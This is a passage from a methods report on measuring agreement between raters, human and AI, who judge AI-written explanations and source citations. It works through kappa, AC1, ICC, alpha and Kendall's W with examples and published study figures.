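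Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, had five families of AI models judge emotional-support conversations. Rank correlations were between 0.47 and 0.63 for single judges and about 0.84 for the five together. For single-rater correlations in that range, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.82 to 0.89 for the average of five raters, so averaging alone could account for the gain. The comparison is rough because they combined the judges with a median, not an average. They describe 0.84 as at or above the human ceiling of about 0.45. If 0.45 is the agreement between individual people, the average of five people would reach about 0.80, and most of the apparent advantage would come from comparing a panel with an individual.

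When raters share errors, the formula overestimates how much adding raters reduces error. Reviewers who discuss the letters before scoring them will pass some of their mistakes to one another, so ten such reviewers reduce error less than ten who work alone.

### When nearly everything passes

Suppose A and B now only pass or fail each letter, in two batches of 100. Most letters pass in one batch, and about half pass in the other.

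| | Mostly good letters | Half good, half bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 85 | 43 |
| Both fail | 1 | 43 |
| Only A passes | 7 | 7 |
| Only B passes | 7 | 7 |
| Percent agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Chance agreement | 85.3% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.05 | 0.72 |

In the first batch, each reviewer passes 92 letters, so chance agreement is 0.92² + 0.08² = 0.853, and kappa is 0.007/0.147, or about 0.05. In the second, each passes 50, so chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is 0.36/0.5, or 0.72. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, in which kappa falls when one verdict is very common, even if the reviewers disagree on the same number of letters.

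In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had three AI models grade research plans against rubrics. Pairs of models agreed between 89.6 and 94.6 per cent of the time on whether a plan was free of ethical issues, but kappa was only 0.18 to 0.25. They agreed less often on whether the plan handled all the criteria, about 80 to 84 per cent of the time, yet kappa was higher, at 0.57 to 0.63. Goel and colleagues say kappa was low on ethics because the large majority of plans had no ethical problem.

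One pair of judges rating machine-learning plans agreed on ethics 94.1 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.215. These figures imply that they would have agreed about 92 per cent of the time by chance. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares an AI judge with human annotators on 664 rubric items and reports lower agreement (89.3 per cent) but a higher kappa (0.76). Those figures imply chance agreement of only about 55 per cent.

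Researchers disagree about how category imbalance affects kappa. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) prefers kappa to another common measure because kappa handles unbalanced categories well. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside kappa and alpha because unbalanced categories can lower both coefficients. A judge can't get a high kappa by always giving the most common verdict, but a kappa of 0.2 from a batch with few failures isn't comparable with a kappa of 0.2 from a balanced batch.

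The main proposed remedy is the coefficient AC1. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement when one category dominates. For example, if two reviewers each judge 90 per cent of good letters and 90 per cent of bad letters correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82 per cent of letters, whatever the proportion of good ones. But their kappa under Gwet's equations is 0.64 if half the letters are good and 0.25 if 95 per cent are.

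AC1 is based on the idea that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing. Gwet estimates how often raters guess from how evenly the verdicts divide. If p is the overall share of passes, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 for a very uneven one. With two categories, a guess matches the other verdict half the time, so chance agreement is half the estimate, or 2p(1 − p). AC1 is calculated by using this value in the formula for kappa. The batch of mostly good letters has a chance agreement of 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.147 and an AC1 of 0.84. For the balanced batch, AC1 is 0.72, the same as kappa. Xie (2013) also recommends AC1 over kappa for unordered categories.

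The main objection to AC1 is that it can be high even when the raters' verdicts are unrelated. If A and B each passed 92 per cent of letters at random, they would agree about 85 per cent of the time. Kappa would be 0, but AC1 would be 0.83, almost the same as the 0.84 for the real reviewers. Gwet's own example has a similar weakness. Two raters classify 125 people, agree that 118 have a trait, and disagree about the other seven. AC1 is 0.94, though the raters never agreed that anyone lacked the trait.

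The theory behind AC1 also assumes that any rating that isn't a guess is correct, so two confident raters could never disagree. That may be reasonable for a diagnosis with a right answer, but it is much less reasonable for the quality of an explanation, where two reviewers can confidently apply different standards.

So the low kappa for the first batch is informative. Each reviewer failed eight letters, and they agreed on just one of them. The lender wants its reviewers to catch bad letters, and on this evidence they can't agree which letters are bad. The ethics figures from Goel and colleagues show similarly little overlap in objections. If the two judges in the machine-learning example objected equally often, each objection by one had only about a one-in-four chance of being shared by the other.

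The evidence is thin, though. If one of the 85 joint passes had been a joint fail, kappa would have been 0.15, and if the single joint fail had been a joint pass, it would have been −0.08. The lender could publish all four counts, or report agreement separately for each verdict, which here is 2 × 85/(92 + 92) = 92 per cent for passes and 2 × 1/(8 + 8) = 12.5 per cent for fails. It would learn more by adding letters known to be bad to the batch, because the reviewers would then have more bad letters to detect.

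### When one rater is stricter

Reviewer A gives four letters scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and reviewer B gives the same letters 1, 2, 3 and 4. They rank the letters identically but never give a letter the same score, so percent agreement is 0 and unweighted kappa is −0.23. The mean squares are 3.33 for letters, 2 for reviewers and 0 for the remainder, so V(letters) is 3.33/2 = 1.67 and V(reviewers) is 2/4 = 0.5. ICC(2,1) is therefore 1.67/2.17 = 0.77, much higher than kappa.

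If the pass mark is 4, A passes the last two letters and B passes only the last. They disagree on one letter in four, even though most readers would find their ICC reassuring.

Some forms of the ICC leave out differences in strictness between reviewers. ICC(3,1), the "consistency" form, omits V(reviewers) from the denominator, so it equals 1 for these four letters. This form is enough for ranking letters, but a cut-off needs an "absolute agreement" form, such as ICC(2,1), which counts differences in strictness as error. If a paper reports an ICC without saying which form it used, the reader can't tell whether those differences were counted.

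Kendall's W, a coefficient for rankings by any number of raters, has the same blind spot. With m raters and n items, and no ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here S is the sum of the squared distances between each item's rank total and the average rank total. The four letters have rank totals of 2, 4, 6 and 8, so S is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, and W is 240/240 = 1. W can be 1 even when alpha is 0. Suppose A scores three letters 3, 4 and 5, and B scores them 1, 2 and 3. The squared difference between the raters is 4 on every letter, and the average squared difference across all pairs of the six scores is also 4. Interval alpha is therefore 1 − 4/4 = 0, but W is still 1.

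W can also overstate agreement when raters don't agree on the ranking. For two raters, it equals (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, so two unrelated rankings (ρ = 0) have a W of 0.5.

Ties can also distort rank correlations on a five-point scale, where many items must share a score. Huang and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of about 0.40 between their AI judges' scores and people's ratings of the conversations, but they used the common shortcut formula, which ignores ties. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was only 0.15 after a correction for ties. Tau is normally about a third lower than Spearman's coefficient, so ties explain only part of the difference, but 0.40 still overstated the agreement.

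Kappa can rise when one reviewer is stricter than the other. Suppose A and B both pass 30 letters out of 100, both fail 30, and disagree on 40. If A alone passes 20 of the 40 and B alone passes the other 20, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.20. If A passes all 40 and B fails them all, their pass rates become 70 and 30 per cent, so chance agreement falls to 0.42 and kappa rises to 0.31. Nominal alpha, which pools the reviewers' verdicts, is about 0.20 in both cases. The lender should probably report each reviewer's average score or pass rate along with any coefficient, because differences in strictness are easiest to see there.

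AI judges also differ in strictness. In tests by Goel and colleagues, all three judges marked a retrained model's machine-learning plans higher than the original model's, but their marks differed greatly from one judge to another.

| Judge | Rubric items satisfied, original model | Rubric items satisfied, retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.2% | 30.2% |
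| GPT-5 Thinking | 18.1% | 23.2% |

Every judge scores the retrained model higher than the other, but the judges disagree about which models would pass a cut-off of 30 per cent. Both would pass with Gemini as the judge, only the retrained one with Claude, and neither with GPT-5. Human experts graded 100 of the research goals, giving credit for imperfect answers, and scored the two models at 73.8 and 79.8 per cent.

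### Where the usual bands come from

Researchers often use published bands to label a coefficient with a word such as "substantial". These bands are also cut-offs, and the people who proposed them offered little support for them.

The best-known scale for interpreting kappa comes from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 labelled values of 0–0.20 slight, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial and 0.81–1 almost perfect. They gave no evidence for these divisions, called them arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one worked example about diagnoses of multiple sclerosis. Nearly fifty years later, *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* describes its kappa of 0.76 as substantial on their scale.

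The customary rule for alpha is to rely on data at 0.80 or above, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. It goes back to Krippendorff's work on content analysis, in which readers sort texts into categories. The reasoning is that the minimum should be higher when a wrong conclusion would do more harm. That supports having a minimum but doesn't justify 0.667 or 0.80 in particular, and a lender would need to consider the harm its own mistakes would do. In his guide to the calculation, Krippendorff sets no threshold and says only that alpha should be far from chance and ideally 1.

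In 1994 the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti divided ICC values at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75 into four bands, which he called, from lowest to highest, poor, fair, good and excellent. He presented them as rules of thumb for judging psychological tests in clinical work. The statistician Joseph Fleiss had already used 0.40 and 0.75 as cut-offs for kappa, with no firmer basis. In 2016 Terry Koo and Mae Li published different bands for the ICC, with boundaries at 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. An ICC of 0.45 is fair according to Cicchetti and poor according to Koo and Li. The four letters on which A and B never gave the same score have an ICC of 0.77, which is excellent on Cicchetti's bands and good on Koo and Li's.

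No single set of bands could suit every rubric, because the coefficients depend on features of the rubric, such as the number of categories, as well as on the raters. Suppose two raters each pick the right category 85 per cent of the time and otherwise choose evenly among the wrong ones. With two equally common categories, their kappa is 0.49, which Landis and Koch would call moderate. With five, it is 0.66, which they would call substantial, so a lender could move up a band just by adding points to its scale, even though its raters were no more accurate.

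### Uncertainty from a small sample

A coefficient from a few dozen letters is an estimate of what the reviewers would achieve on a long run of similar letters. For kappa, a simple approximation to the standard error is

standard error ≈ √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / n) / (1 − chance agreement)

where n is the number of items. The approximation treats chance agreement as known, and it is poor for very lopsided verdicts such as the 92 per cent passes above. For the balanced batch it gives √(0.86 × 0.14/100)/0.5, or 0.069. About two standard errors either side of 0.72 makes a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.86. If the lender had seen the same proportions in only 25 letters, the interval would be 0.45 to 0.99, which stretches from moderate to almost perfect.

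Agreement can be hard to classify even in a study with 100 items. Goel and colleagues compared GPT-5's preferences between research plans with the majority preference of three human experts on 100 samples. They found a kappa of 0.44, with an interval of about 0.24 to 0.64, so agreement could be fair, moderate or substantial on Landis and Koch's scale.

A single item can change the ICC substantially. Among the first ten letters, both reviewers gave letter 9 a score of 1. Removing it lowers ICC(2,1) from 0.88 to 0.80, because the remaining letters vary less in score.

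*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three human examiners and three AI models mark the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The AI panel's alpha was 2.1 times the human panel's. Most of that gap came from three answers to one question, on a point the regulations don't cover. Without those three answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. But removing examiner A also raised the human panel's alpha, to 0.76, so with only 15 answers it is difficult to tell whether the question or the examiner caused the disagreement. Differences in strictness may also have contributed, since examiners A and B had a rank correlation of 0.55 but a weighted kappa of only 0.38.

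For alpha and the ICC, analysts often get an interval by bootstrapping. They draw letters at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the coefficient. They repeat this several thousand times, and the interval is the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results. Each draw must take whole letters, with all their scores, because splitting up a letter's scores would destroy the agreement the coefficient measures. A lender that requires an alpha of at least 0.667 should compare that minimum with the lower end of the interval, because an estimate of 0.70 from 20 letters could easily come from reviewers whose long-run alpha is 0.55.

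## How far raters agree on the quality of explanations

People who rate AI-written explanations usually agree only weakly on their quality. They tend to agree more when they can check the explanation against something, such as a worked solution, and they agree very well on some narrow yes-or-no questions. Most of this research is only indirect evidence about the lender's reviewers, because it covers AI explanations of school problems, medical cases or news claims, and rarely a model's reasons for its own decision.

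### Whether low agreement is a defect

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) recruited 75 crowdworkers to rate 15 question-answering systems that supported each answer with sentences from Wikipedia. Five of the systems were artificial, assembled from correct and random answers and sentences. Each worker rated 25 answers from one system. Agreement between workers, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.42 on whether the answer was correct, 0.33 on whether the explanation helped them understand how the system reached the answer, and 0.30 on whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct.

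Schuff and colleagues wanted to know how automatic scores relate to users' opinions, which are subjective and possibly noisy. They were not trying to attach a clean label to each explanation, so they do not read such figures as a sign of poor annotation, as researchers commonly do. On this view, if an explanation helps half its readers and annoys the rest, the split is a fact about the explanation, and a procedure that forced the raters to agree would hide it. They add that researchers can still compare whole systems using noisy responses, given suitable statistics.

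The argument is sound for the average opinion of a defined group of users. It doesn't establish that raters disagree because their opinions differ, since careless clicking also lowers kappa (the study had two attention checks to catch the worst of it). Asking the same people twice would help separate the two causes, because settled opinions should stay the same. *CQA-Eval* (2025), which tested ways of evaluating AI answers to clinical questions, included this kind of check on its raters. The argument is also little help to a lender that wants to pass or fail a single letter.

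### Scores and rankings

In *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked five English-speaking adults to rate several systems' explanations of whether 30 news claims were true. They scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

| Criterion | Krippendorff's alpha | Alpha after normalising | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|---|
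| Misleadingness | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Informativeness | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Soundness | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Readability | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.64 |

Wang and colleagues defend the ratings by arguing that judging explanations is subjective. Each annotator may use the scale consistently but differently from the others, which lowers alpha even when they agree about which explanations are better. Wang and colleagues also calculated W on the annotators' rankings of the systems, and the result suggests that the order of the systems is reasonably stable.

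Their normalised figures weaken the first part of this defence. Normalising is meant to remove differences in how annotators use the scale, but alpha did not rise above 0.37, and for misleadingness it hardly changed. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about the explanations themselves.

The second part is stronger, but W measures agreement about whole systems. An annotator's ranking of systems draws on many explanations, so odd scores for single explanations tend to cancel out. Some of the systems were also easy to tell apart. One joined together sentences from news reports, and another had received the correct verdict in advance. W also slightly overstates the agreement, since five unrelated rankings would have an average W of 0.2. Values of 0.64 to 0.79 correspond to an average rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.74 between two annotators, which is still respectable.

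The ratings can support the paper's claim that one system explains better than another, but the alphas are the relevant figures for a lender that uses a cut-off.

### Which criteria raters agree on

Rater agreement varied most across criteria in *EduIllustrate* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models explain school problems with text and diagrams. Twenty graduate students in science subjects or education scored 30 explanations as 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of seven criteria.

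| Criterion | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 0.84 |
| Match between diagram and problem | 0.80 |
| Teaching effectiveness | 0.68 |
| Clarity of notation and formatting | 0.67 |
| Coordination of text and diagrams | 0.64 |
| Layout of diagrams | 0.32 |
| Consistent style across diagrams | 0.30 |

The raters had the correct solution in front of them, so they could check the reasoning line by line and see whether a diagram showed the right triangle. Other studies fit the same pattern. In the news study, alpha was highest for misleadingness, the only criterion that Wang and colleagues defined in terms of the true verdict. Schuff and colleagues found the most agreement on whether the answer was correct. In *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025), five people rated a model's answers about sets of medical images, and alpha was 0.37 for completeness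 but 0.22 for clarity.

The pattern has exceptions. Raters in *EduIllustrate* agreed poorly on layout, even though overlapping labels are a visible fault, and fairly well on teaching effectiveness, which sounds more like a matter of opinion. Bi and colleagues think the two criteria with the weakest agreement need better definitions. Lack of preparation is not an obvious cause of the disagreement. Before scoring, the raters had studied a good and a bad example for every criterion, with extra attention to these two, and alpha across the criteria had passed 0.60 in a pilot on five explanations.

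In the study closest to the lender's situation, raters agreed least about faithfulness. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) concerns models that make predictions from patients' measurements over time. A language model described the prediction model's internal features in words, and clinicians each compared 50 pairs of these explanations. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.18 for how actionable the explanations were, 0.04 for their concept-level reasoning and −0.06 for faithfulness. One clinician gave the same verdict on faithfulness in 45 of the 50 comparisons.

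The paper attributes the low figures to small differences in quality, the difficulty of judging free text on several implicit criteria, and raters' different habits in calling ties. When neither of two raters called a tie on concept-level reasoning, they picked the same side 68 per cent of the time. Chance alone could produce agreement 50 per cent of the time or more. Agreement on faithfulness may be low for a simpler reason, given by Jacovi and Goldberg, which is that a reader of the text cannot see what the model did.

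### Experts and medical explanations

Raters with medical training can still disagree. *MedTutor* (Jang, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns radiology reports into teaching material for junior doctors. Radiologists scored its output for 50 cases on a scale of 1 to 5. The main text refers to two radiologists and gives an alpha of 0.661 for textbook summaries, 0.493 for the relevance of the research papers the system retrieved, and 0.048 for multiple-choice questions. An appendix refers to three radiologists and gives 0.627, 0.474 and 0.114 for what appear to be the same tasks.

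The tasks rank in the same order in both sets of figures, so the mismatch does not affect the conclusion that agreement depended heavily on the task. However, the main text describes agreement as moderate to good on most tasks, while six of the eight alphas in the appendix are below 0.40. The lowest, −0.228, is for the main teaching text written by one of the two language models.

*Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026) had five pathologists and three clinicians rate explanatory texts in Japanese. The highest single-rater reliability, ICC(2,1), for any one model's texts was only 0.138 among the pathologists and 0.226 among the clinicians. Averaging the ratings within each group raised these figures to 0.444 and 0.466. At that rate, researchers would need to average ratings from about 25 pathologists to reach a reliability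 of 0.80.

Individual experts may rate somewhat more reliably than individual laypeople. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five clinicians and ten laypeople rated 90 responses that three chatbots gave to medical cases. The reliability of the average rating was 0.49 for the clinicians and 0.50 for the laypeople. Since there were twice as many laypeople, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.16 for one clinician and 0.09 for one layperson. The gap may not be due to expertise, though, because the groups rated different qualities, such as medical accuracy for the clinicians and ease of understanding for the laypeople.

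### Chain-of-thought text

The highest agreement figures, and some of the lowest, are for the reasoning that language models write before an answer. In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026), two people judged whether 1,000 deliberately corrupted reasoning texts were still coherent, and their kappa was 0.93. A text counted as coherent if it was a recognisable attempt at the question that discussed the right things and moved towards an answer, even if it contained wrong numbers or faulty logic. This is much easier to judge than how good the reasoning is.

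*Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) asked annotators whether a model's first reasoning about an audio clip or a continued version was better. Two people annotated each of 96 pairs, and they agreed half the time, with a kappa of −0.09. Annotators preferred the continued version in 65 per cent of cases. This is compatible with the low agreement, because two people who each independently chose the continued version 65 per cent of the time, with no ties, would agree on about 55 per cent of pairs. The annotators may have generally liked continued reasoning without agreeing on which continuations were improvements.

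The main results are below. They are not a league table, because the coefficients measure different things.

| Study | What people rated | Raters and items | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuff and colleagues | Answers with supporting sentences | 75 crowdworkers, 25 answers each | Seven points for explanations | Weighted kappa 0.30 and 0.33 |
| Wang and colleagues | Explanations of news verdicts | 5 adults, 30 claims | Five points | Alpha 0.10 to 0.36 |
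| Bi and colleagues | Illustrated school explanations | 20 graduate students, 30 explanations | Three levels | Alpha 0.30 to 0.84 |
| Jang and colleagues | Radiology teaching material | 2 or 3 radiologists, 50 cases | Five points | Alpha 0.05 to 0.66 (two raters), −0.23 to 0.63 (three) |
| *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* | Explanatory pathology texts | 5 pathologists and 3 clinicians | Numerical | Best ICC for one rater 0.14 and 0.23 |
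| *Faithful or Just Plausible?* | Chatbots' medical responses | 5 clinicians and 10 laypeople, 90 responses | Numerical | ICC for the average 0.49 and 0.50 |
| *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* | Answers about medical images | 5 people | Ordered scores | Alpha 0.22 and 0.37 |
| *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* | Explanations of a clinical model | Clinicians, 50 pairs each | Preference or tie | Fleiss' kappa −0.06 to 0.18 |
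| *Long Listening Thoughts* | Reasoning about audio | 2 annotators per pair, 96 pairs | Preference | Kappa −0.09 |
| *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* | Corrupted reasoning | 2 people, 1,000 texts | Yes or no | Kappa 0.93 |

### When the explanations are all much alike

The prevalence problem explains some of the low figures. The annotators in *Long Listening Thoughts* also judged whether the reasoning was valid. They agreed 94 per cent of the time, but kappa was −0.03 because they found nearly all of it valid. The two annotators with a kappa of 0.93 for corrupted reasoning agreed only slightly more often, about 97 per cent of the time if roughly a quarter of those texts failed.

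In *AVCORP* (2026), a study of AI reasoning in a game of deception, two annotators passed all 200 pieces of reasoning and an AI judge passed 199. The judge matched each annotator on 199 verdicts, but their kappa is 0. Between the two annotators, kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero). The paper therefore also uses a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which with two possible verdicts is twice the proportion of matches, minus one. For the judge and either annotator it is 0.99. Like a high AC1, that figure is no evidence that the annotators would recognise bad reasoning.

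The same thing happens on longer scales. In *MedTutor*, the radiologists gave identical scores to the teaching texts by the stronger of the two language models 72 per cent of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet alpha was 0.354. They evidently agreed that the texts were roughly similar in quality but not on which were slightly better. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, the clinicians gave the three chatbots average scores of 4.10, 4.06 and 4.02 for logical consistency, so there was hardly any difference between the chatbots for them to agree on.

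A narrow range of scores may explain some of the low agreement between raters, but not all of it. In *EduIllustrate*, an AI judge also scored ten models on a larger set of problems. The models' average scores ranged from 37 to 95 per cent for logical coherence but only from 82 to 92 per cent for consistent style across diagrams, which may be why the human raters' alpha for style was so low. The averages for layout ranged much more widely, from 48 to 85 per cent, yet the human raters agreed almost as little on layout as on style.

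### Why the figures cannot be compared directly

Coefficients can differ as much for real ratings as they did for the ten loan letters. When raters judged answers about medical images, alpha was 0.37 and the ICC was 0.76 for completeness, and 0.22 and 0.62 for clarity. These ICCs describe the average of five raters. Converted to a single rater, they fall to 0.39 and 0.25, so averaging accounts for nearly all of the gap between alpha and the ICC. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the alpha of 0.37 is 0.13 to 0.56.

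Reliability also depends on how many raters' scores are averaged. In *EduIllustrate*, the alpha of 0.30 for consistent style implies a reliability of about 0.90 for the average of all 20 raters and 0.56 for the average of three, unless discussing borderline cases during training led the raters to share errors.

Researchers also differ in how they correct for chance agreement. *CQA-Eval* uses Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters who guess would choose every category equally often, and argues that it captures agreement among experts better than Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Randolph's kappa would be 0.88 for the 94 per cent agreement on valid reasoning in *Long Listening Thoughts*, compared with a Cohen's kappa of −0.03.

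Merging points on the scale after scoring also affects measured agreement. *CQA-Eval* merged some of its five-point ratings into three points. Jang and colleagues did the same before calculating alpha, treating 1 and 2 as one score and 4 and 5 as another. A 4 and a 5 then count as perfect agreement, but the gap between a 3 and a 4 grows from a quarter of the scale to half.

Studies may use the same word for different qualities. "Coherence" for the corrupted texts meant a recognisable attempt, whereas in *EduIllustrate* it meant that the reasoning flowed from premises to conclusion. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a 2025 seminar at which Timo Speith, a philosopher who works on explainable AI, described a review of 160 publications. He had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations, with many overlapping terms.

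### Which ratings reach print

Most research on explainable AI does not involve human raters. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) identified 18,254 papers on the subject in a large database. Of these, 253 mentioned human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128 of those (0.7 per cent of the total) had tested an explanation method with people. The true share is probably higher, because some papers include a user study without mentioning it in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five had evaluated explanations with users.

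The count covers whether people took part in testing an explanation method, not whether the researchers reported how far those people agreed. At most 0.7 per cent of the papers could therefore have reported agreement. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not give the number of participants, which is needed to convert the reliability of an average rating into the reliability of a single rater.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers studies in which "inter-rater agreement" refers to agreement on a diagnosis or a grade. In one of them, kappa rose from "moderate" to "substantial" when the raters had AI assistance. Doctors who agree on the diagnosis may still disagree about the explanation, so searching papers for the phrase would not settle how far raters agree on the quality of explanations.

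Researchers can disagree even about what a paper reports. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) coded 284 papers for how they described human evaluation of long AI-written texts. On yes-or-no questions, its contributing coders matched the lead authors 81 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.51, though this check used only five papers. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a similar survey of research on language technology, had 79.2 per cent agreement and an alpha of 0.585. An alpha of 0.8 is a demanding target for ratings of explanation quality if researchers looking for stated facts reach only 0.5 to 0.6.

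Published agreement may be higher than a buyer or auditor would get. *RECAP* (2026), which had people rank chains of thought about images, admitted only annotators who reached a kappa of 0.70 with a reference ranking on five samples. Two of the paper's authors had helped to produce that ranking. The researchers could also drop anyone whose average agreement with the other annotators fell below 0.40, although nobody was dropped. Such screening excludes careful annotators with different standards as well as careless ones.

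The choice of explanations can have a similar effect. Suh and colleagues found studies that compared a new method with an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors or faulty logic. Raters will easily agree on which is better, but that agreement is a poor guide to how they would judge two competent explanations.

Researchers can also choose a coefficient after seeing the scores or leave out a low one, which can make their ratings look more reliable than those in papers that report the lower figures too. *Long Listening Thoughts* relies on raw agreement where one verdict dominates, and Wang and colleagues supplement alpha with W. Both papers explain their choices and report the lower figures, so readers can check them.

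## How far raters agree on traceability

Raters can assess source traceability by checking a claim against the cited source. In most recent studies, trained annotators agree more on whether a source supports a claim than raters usually do on how good an explanation is. They have more trouble agreeing when the source supports only part of the claim. Process traceability is partly a matter of fact, which needs no raters, and partly a judgement about whether the records are good enough.

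### Checking a claim against its source

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, set out a two-step procedure called Attributable to Identified Sources. In the first step, the annotator reads the system's output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and decides whether the meaning is clear. "He was 25 years old" is clear if the user has just asked how old George Harrison was when an album came out, but not on its own. Seeing the source at this stage might make a vague sentence look clear by supplying the missing context.

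If the output is clear, the annotator reads the source and judges whether it would be accurate to say "according to the source", followed by the output. The source must support every part, so one unsupported detail fails the whole output. A claim can pass even if its source is wrong, because the test only checks whether the source supports it.

Nine full-time annotators rated the outputs, with five annotators per output. They first completed a pilot in which they wrote down their reasons and received feedback.

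| What the system wrote | Alpha, meaning is clear | Alpha, source supports it | Pairs of ratings that match on support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in a conversation | 0.91 | 0.76 | 89% |
| Conversational answers based on Wikipedia | 0.60 | 0.79 | 88% |
| News summaries | 0.46 | 0.69 | 89% |
| Descriptions of tables | 0.84 | 0.74 | 92% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Rashkin and colleagues chose models for their widely varied outputs, including some that wrote answers without seeing the source. Such variation makes a high alpha easier to reach, and a current system's mistakes may be harder to spot. Annotators could also flag an item and leave it unrated, for instance if the source required expert knowledge, whereas a lender's reviewers could not skip a difficult clause.

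The annotators agreed less with experts than with each other. The experts, two of the researchers, judged 50 news summaries and 50 conversational answers and agreed on joint verdicts. Alpha between the annotators and these verdicts on support was 0.61 for the summaries and 0.54 for the answers. The experts were generally stricter. For example, only the annotators accepted a passage about "Mayer" as support for a claim about John Mayer. Alpha was close to zero on whether the summaries were clear. Annotators who train together can evidently come to share a standard that other careful readers would reject.

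Newer studies report similar or higher agreement. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which classifies citation failures in AI search tools, reports an alpha of at least 0.81 among three annotators. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators agreed on 87.8 per cent of 49 claims, which would give a kappa of about 0.76 if half the claims had support.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests whether language models can back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. Two annotators sorted 70 pairs of claims and quotes into three levels of support and agreed on 91.4 per cent of them, with a kappa of 0.85 (95 per cent interval roughly 0.74 to 0.97). Even the lower end of that interval is above most of the figures for explanation quality. The format probably helped, because the annotators read a short quote instead of searching a long document for the relevant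 lines. A lender could get the same benefit by requiring its assistant to quote the policy as well as cite it.

### The TREC support evaluation

The largest comparison comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs to test search systems. One of its competitions covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using documents found by a search. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of NIST's human assessors with those of GPT-4o, an AI model, on answers from 45 entries.

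Each assessor read a sentence and the first passage it cited, then chose "full support" if the passage supported all the information in the sentence, "partial support" if it supported some, or "no support" if it supported none. A sentence without a citation automatically counted as "no support".

For 22 topics, assessors labelled 6,742 pairs from scratch, and their labels matched GPT-4o's 56 per cent of the time. For another 14 topics, with 4,165 pairs, they saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and the match rate was 72 per cent. Kappa, calculated from the label totals, is about 0.33 for the first group and 0.57 for the second. The higher kappa is weaker evidence of agreement, because an assessor who sees a label may accept it without checking carefully.

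A different person then judged 537 pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. For pairs from the first condition, this independent judge matched GPT-4o 51 per cent of the time and the original assessor 31 per cent. For the second condition, the figures were 52 and 37 per cent. Thakur and colleagues also report low kappas for this exercise, between −0.03 and 0.29, but these are a poor guide to agreement in general because the sample contained only disputed pairs. For each pair, the independent judge could match at most one of the two earlier labels.

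The results give a rough upper limit on agreement between people. If the independent judge had confirmed every label on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, the judge would have matched the assessor on those 56 per cent of pairs and on 31 per cent of the other 44 per cent, or about 70 per cent of all pairs. The same calculation gives 78 per cent for agreement between the judge and GPT-4o. This is a good reason not to treat a single assessor's label as the correct answer, although one judge is not enough to establish that GPT-4o was more accurate than the assessors.

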